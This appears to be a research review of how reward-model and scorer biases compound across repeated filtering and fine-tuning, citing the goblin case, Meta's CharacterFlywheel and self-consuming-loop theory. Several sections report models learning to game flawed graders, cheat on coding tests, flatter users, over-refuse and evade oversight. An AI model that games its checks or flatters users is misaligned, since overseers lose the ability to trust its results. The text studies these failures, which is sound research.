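A smaller experiment from the same study did include a control. The researchers took GPT-3.5's own answers to opinion questions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered ones. The first copy scored higher than the second on every other set of questions except the emails and the choice between programs, which were the least like the training questions. This is good evidence that the effect of filtering for one flaw can spread to related tasks, and that it weakens as the tasks become less like the training questions.

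School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, consists of short tasks whose prompts state a flawed grading method. In one, the model writes a thank-you note and is scored on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on these low-stakes examples led models to exploit flaws in new environments, and sometimes to misbehave in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on harmless exploits led to exploits that require serious harm and evading oversight. The training examples in both cases showed deliberate exploitation, a much stronger signal than the mild excess of lists or praise in ordinary filtered data.

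Later results show that learned cheating can spread narrowly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable flaws. On new coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, but the model already exploited those tasks often, which left less room for an increase. Copies that had first learned a set of rules against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat on code, but they exploited the School of Reward Hacks tasks less than the ordinary model did.

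How far exploitation spreads to untrained exploits also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5%. A developer who tests only one model family could misjudge the risk in another.

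Exploits can also carry over to harder problems of the same kind. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles during reinforcement learning also cheated on LeetCode programming problems. Cheating accounted for 10% to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests, a smaller share than on an easier set of programming problems. The researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of cheating successfully on harder problems.

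*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the largest spread from one kind of flaw to another. It trained a model to exploit flaws in one area and tested it in others. Training the model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These figures give some support to the concern that a trained bias could bring others with it. But the training was meant to find exploits, so the figures are weak evidence about a model fine-tuned once on answers that a slightly biased scorer preferred.

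## Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning

Developers often repeat the cycle, drawing new candidates from the fine-tuned model, filtering them and training again. A trait the scorer favors can then become more common with each round, even if every model matches the trait's rate in its training data exactly, because each round filters outputs in which the previous round has already raised that rate.

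### How a bias compounds

Take again a scorer that picks the answer with a list in 75% of the pairs where only one answer has one. With two answers per prompt, the filter turns a rate of p into p + 0.5p(1−p). If each new model writes lists exactly as often as its training data, the rate rises like this:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a list | 20% | 28% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 74% |

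No model in this series shows amplification beyond the data it was trained on. Comparing the fifth model (74%) with the first round's training data (28%) would wrongly suggest amplification, so a test for it has to compare each model with the data from the same round.

After ten rounds, the rate is 99%. Repetition also weakens the protection that a small pool gives against rare flaws. A flaw in one answer out of 10,000 becomes about 1.5 times as common in each early round and passes 50% in the 23rd round. With a small dataset, the flaw may disappear by chance before then. If the first round keeps 2,000 answers, there is about a 74% chance that none of them contains the flaw, and a model that copied them exactly would never produce it again.

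In most of the direct comparisons described earlier, models showed less of the scorer's bias than their training data did. This slows compounding but doesn't stop it. If training closes 80% of the gap between the current model's rate and the data rate, the rate of lists still reaches 63% after five rounds and keeps rising.

The overall rate of lists can stay about the same even as the model moves toward the scorer's preferences. In the earlier example, the scorer favors lists on 35% of prompts and prose on the rest. After three rounds, the overall rate is about 20%, as it was at the start, but lists appear in 50% of answers where the scorer favors them and in 4% of answers elsewhere.

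### Mixing in original answers

A developer can limit compounding by adding unfiltered answers from the original model to each round's data. If these answers make up a share m of the data and the current rate is p, the new rate is 0.2m + (1−m)(p + 0.5p(1−p)). The rate levels off where the original answers lower it by as much as selection raises it.

| Share of original answers | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | End point |
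|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 74% | 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 61% | 83% |
| 25% | 26% | 45% | 57% |
| 50% | 24% | 30% | 31% |

The unfiltered answers have to come from the original model or another fixed source. If half the data consists of unfiltered answers from the current model, the rate of lists reaches 45% after five rounds and still approaches 100%, because those answers already include lists at the latest rate.

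Restarting from the original weights in each round can also help, but only if the trained model produces lists less often than its training data does. Suppose training closes 80% of the gap between the original model's 20% rate and the rate in the latest data. Lists then settle at 65%, the same as if the model exactly copied data containing 20% original answers. If the restarted model copies its data exactly, restarting makes no difference, because the data still contains the bias from earlier rounds.

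### The theory of retraining on curated outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the current model produces n candidates, and the filter keeps one at random, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's score. The next model matches the distribution of kept outputs exactly. The calculation above is the case with two candidates and a score bonus of log 3 for a list, and the raffle from the discussion of larger pools is the case with more candidates.

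The proof assumes that scores have an upper limit r\*, which the original model can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The average of e^r then rises in every round by at least

((n−1)/n) · Var(e^r) / e^(r\*),

where the variance is across the current model's outputs. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs score higher than others. In the long run it approaches its maximum and the variance disappears. If the original model gives the top-scoring outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to the original model restricted to those outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

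The size of a bias therefore affects how fast the loop converges, but the end point depends only on which outputs score highest. If a tiny bonus for lists is enough to give one answer with a list the highest score outright, every answer eventually contains a list. Lists eventually disappear, even with a large bonus, if the top-scoring answer is in prose.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that when n is very large, t rounds produce the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. With a three-to-one preference for lists, five rounds multiply the odds of a list by 3^5, or 243, which raises the rate of lists from 20% to 98%. Repeating a mild filter can move a model as far as reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, provided that each model copies its data well.

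They illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the score was the classifier's highest confidence across the ten categories. This score was not designed to favor any category, but the mix still became increasingly uneven because the classifier's confidence varied between categories. A feature can therefore compound merely because it accompanies high scores, like the lists in the earlier example of complete and incomplete answers.

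When real images made up two thirds of the data, the categories stayed roughly balanced while the average score still rose. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop that mixes in original data keeps a higher average of e^r than the original data alone. They also prove an upper bound on the loop's KL divergence from the original data, but only if that data makes up more than (n−1)/n of the total, which is half for n = 2 and about 94% for n = 16. These thresholds are probably far higher than necessary. In the two-answer example with exactly half original answers, the proof gives no bound, but the divergence at the end point is only about 0.03.

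Later work changes the assumption of a single fixed scorer. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets preferences vary between people, and reaches the same limit when it ignores that variation. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the outcome of repeated retraining depends on the quality of the verifier that filters the data.

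Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that conflicting scorers can prevent collapse without any original data. Each selection uses one of two scorers, chosen at random. If the scorers favor clearly different outputs, and every other output becomes less likely in each round, the model keeps producing some outputs that one scorer rates highly and some that the other does.

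Using scorers with opposing biases can prevent collapse without preserving the original rate. Suppose one scorer favors lists three to one and the other favors prose three to one. With very large pools and equal use of the scorers, the share of lists settles at 50%, even if it started at 20%. If the scorer that favors lists makes 70% of the selections, the share settles at 90%. If both scorers favored lists, using two would not prevent collapse.

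Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a training loop in which users' preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. Without reference data, the loop can reach many end points, and an output with a large enough early advantage takes over. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts. Their analysis may also apply to pipelines that retrain the reward model on fresh user preferences, since users who get used to lists could come to expect them.

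Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), where attackers tampered with the preferences on 20% of data pairs.

### Repetition without a scorer

In theory, repeated fine-tuning without selection should leave a bias unchanged. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repetition alone is harmless in practice. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. They then fine-tuned each new model on unselected outputs of the previous one, restarting from the original weights every time.

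The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, an effusive mystical tone was still present after 20 rounds but had not grown stronger. In a variant where the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, defined as an increase of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

The rare increases from ordinary fine-tuning were fragile. In one setting, a trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and faded when it had trained on 26. In reruns of the later rounds with new random seeds, sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10 attempts and superstitious optimism grew in none. Several of these cases used only 30 or 40 examples per round, so chance probably played a large part. With 30 examples in a round, a 20% rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

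Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, using the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the latest weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original weights. Always preferring new answers to old ones works like a scorer that rewards whatever has already changed, although no judge chose between the answers. The measurements are fairly coarse, since they used only 12 questions per trait, scored by GPT-4o-mini.

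### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-known case in a deployed product, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and other creatures often in metaphors. The company published its investigation as *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

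The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how consistently the reward favored those outputs across datasets, not how much higher it scored them.

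The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, though from a much lower starting point. The company concluded that the style had transferred from the Nerdy training to other contexts.

It also described a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style and some rewarded answers contain a creature word. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training. Some of those answers become supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

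OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex.

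The account is good evidence that a narrow scorer bias can spread to other prompts and reach the next model's training data. But it does not show how much of the increase came from fine-tuning and how much from reinforcement learning. The parallel rise suggests that at least some of the spread happened during reinforcement learning. The increase in GPT-5.5 could come from its fine-tuning data, from rewards still in use when its training began, or from both. OpenAI does not report how common creature words were in that data, so we cannot compare their rate in the data with their rate in the model's output.

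The loop can also work if fine-tuning only reproduces the rates in its data. If reinforcement learning makes a word ten times as common and the next model copies the resulting answers, that model starts with the higher rate. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, OpenAI could train two copies of the same model, one on the original fine-tuning data and one on a version with the creature metaphors rewritten, and count creature mentions in each copy's answers before any reinforcement learning.

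A later experiment shows that fine-tuning alone can spread such a habit between prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of small models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy. The habit spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

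Zhao and colleagues could partly predict the spread before training by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. The more the two differed, the more narrowly the behavior tended to stay with its prompt. Across four behaviors, this correlation averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another. Their training data probably mentioned goblins far more often than OpenAI's did, so the experiment shows that this route is possible, but not how much it contributed to ChatGPT's habit.

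### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta monitored its loop much more systematically. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and April 2025.

For every version, the team rebuilt its filtered dataset from recent conversations. It drew candidates for each prompt from the most suitable model in a pool, then applied the usual best-of-n filter with a threshold. The fine-tuning mix also contained safety data, examples of image generation and search, and Meta's earlier fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1. The team included the Llama 3.1 data to maintain performance on standard benchmarks, but it may also have had a stabilizing effect, as original data does in the theory.

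After supervised fine-tuning, every version also went through DPO and reinforcement learning, so comparing versions cannot isolate the effect of repeated filtering.

Emoji use varied more than any other stylistic feature the team tracked, and it spiked in versions 11 and 12. The team responded by changing its annotator instructions and data mix, and emoji use fell in versions 13 to 15. The models also overused stock phrases, including "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Thinning out such phrases in the fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts reduced their use in live traffic by 60%.

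Version 12 was also the clearest failure. The reward model gave it a 70.7% win rate over the previous version on prompts from user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a week-long test with real users, the number of people engaging barely changed (+0.05%), while engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting the reward model during reinforcement learning. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

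A team that looked only at engagement would have missed the emoji problem and had good reason to continue in the same direction. Version 11 also had the spike, but it was one of the most successful releases, with gains of 4.47% and 18.2% on the same two measures.

To catch such changes earlier, the team compares stylistic features of accepted and rejected candidates, such as the number of emojis or the use of phrases like "I feel like...", which shows the effect of selection. The team also counts these features after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Together, these counts could show whether fine-tuning pushed a feature above its rate in the accepted answers before reinforcement learning had any effect. However, the published charts give one figure per version rather than one per training stage.

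In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation history in the prompts, because models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. In a loop built on user traffic, those turns often come from earlier versions of the model, so a habit could also compound through imitation. The reward model could also have favored an excited tone that tends to come with emojis, which deleting the emojis would not remove.

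The team also kept a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings out of reinforcement learning, but still used it to help rank candidates for the filtered dataset. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so the model was prone to reward flattery. Repeated filtering could still compound that bias, though more slowly than reinforcement learning.

### Whether monitored loops correct themselves

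Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting because unwanted spikes disappeared within a few versions. False refusals, for example, exceeded 30% on internal prompts in versions 5 and 6 and ended at about 20%. This is good evidence that a team can reverse a trend it has noticed. But the emoji spike reversed only because people saw it, decided it was a problem and changed the data.

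The correction was also partial. The share of responses with emojis was 238.5% higher in version 15 than in version 1, so emoji use settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one, though the higher level may suit a social chat product.

Correction can be slow even after a company has measured the problem. OpenAI had counted its models' mentions of goblins by late 2025, but the habit continued through GPT-5.4 and into GPT-5.5. A correction can arrive a generation late when the next model starts training before the company has finished investigating the last one.

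Comparing each model only with its predecessor makes slow growth hard to see. With the same scorer as before, a feature that appears in 2% of answers at the start rises to 3% after one round and 14% after five. Detecting the rise from 2% to 3% with 80% probability takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. After five rounds, about 80 answers each from the latest model and the original are enough. A developer should therefore keep the original model and compare each new one with it. Different kinds of prompts should also be checked separately.

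Undoing the growth by filtering can take as long as the growth did. If the share of answers with lists has reached 74% and the developer switches to a scorer that is equally biased against lists, another five rounds bring the share down to 18%. If every answer contains a list, filtering cannot reduce the share, because there are no answers without lists to keep. Returning to the original model and filtering its answers with a corrected scorer is faster, but it discards whatever else the later rounds improved.

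Updating the scorer is necessary in a long loop but may not remove a bias. One of Meta's reward models predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on the latest batch in its training data, but only 56–58% on later batches. A fixed scorer can become unreliable within a few months. Retraining it on the current model's answers carries a different risk, because the feature it is biased toward may already correlate with quality in those answers. Hahm and colleagues found that repeating the full process, including training the reward model, did not fix their planted biases without sacrificing answer quality.

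Outsiders can do little to check whether companies' corrections work. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on eight developers' models up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Companies can also change a model without renaming it, as Xiaomi did when it replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version three days after releasing it in September 2026. Measurements taken a few days apart could therefore describe different models.
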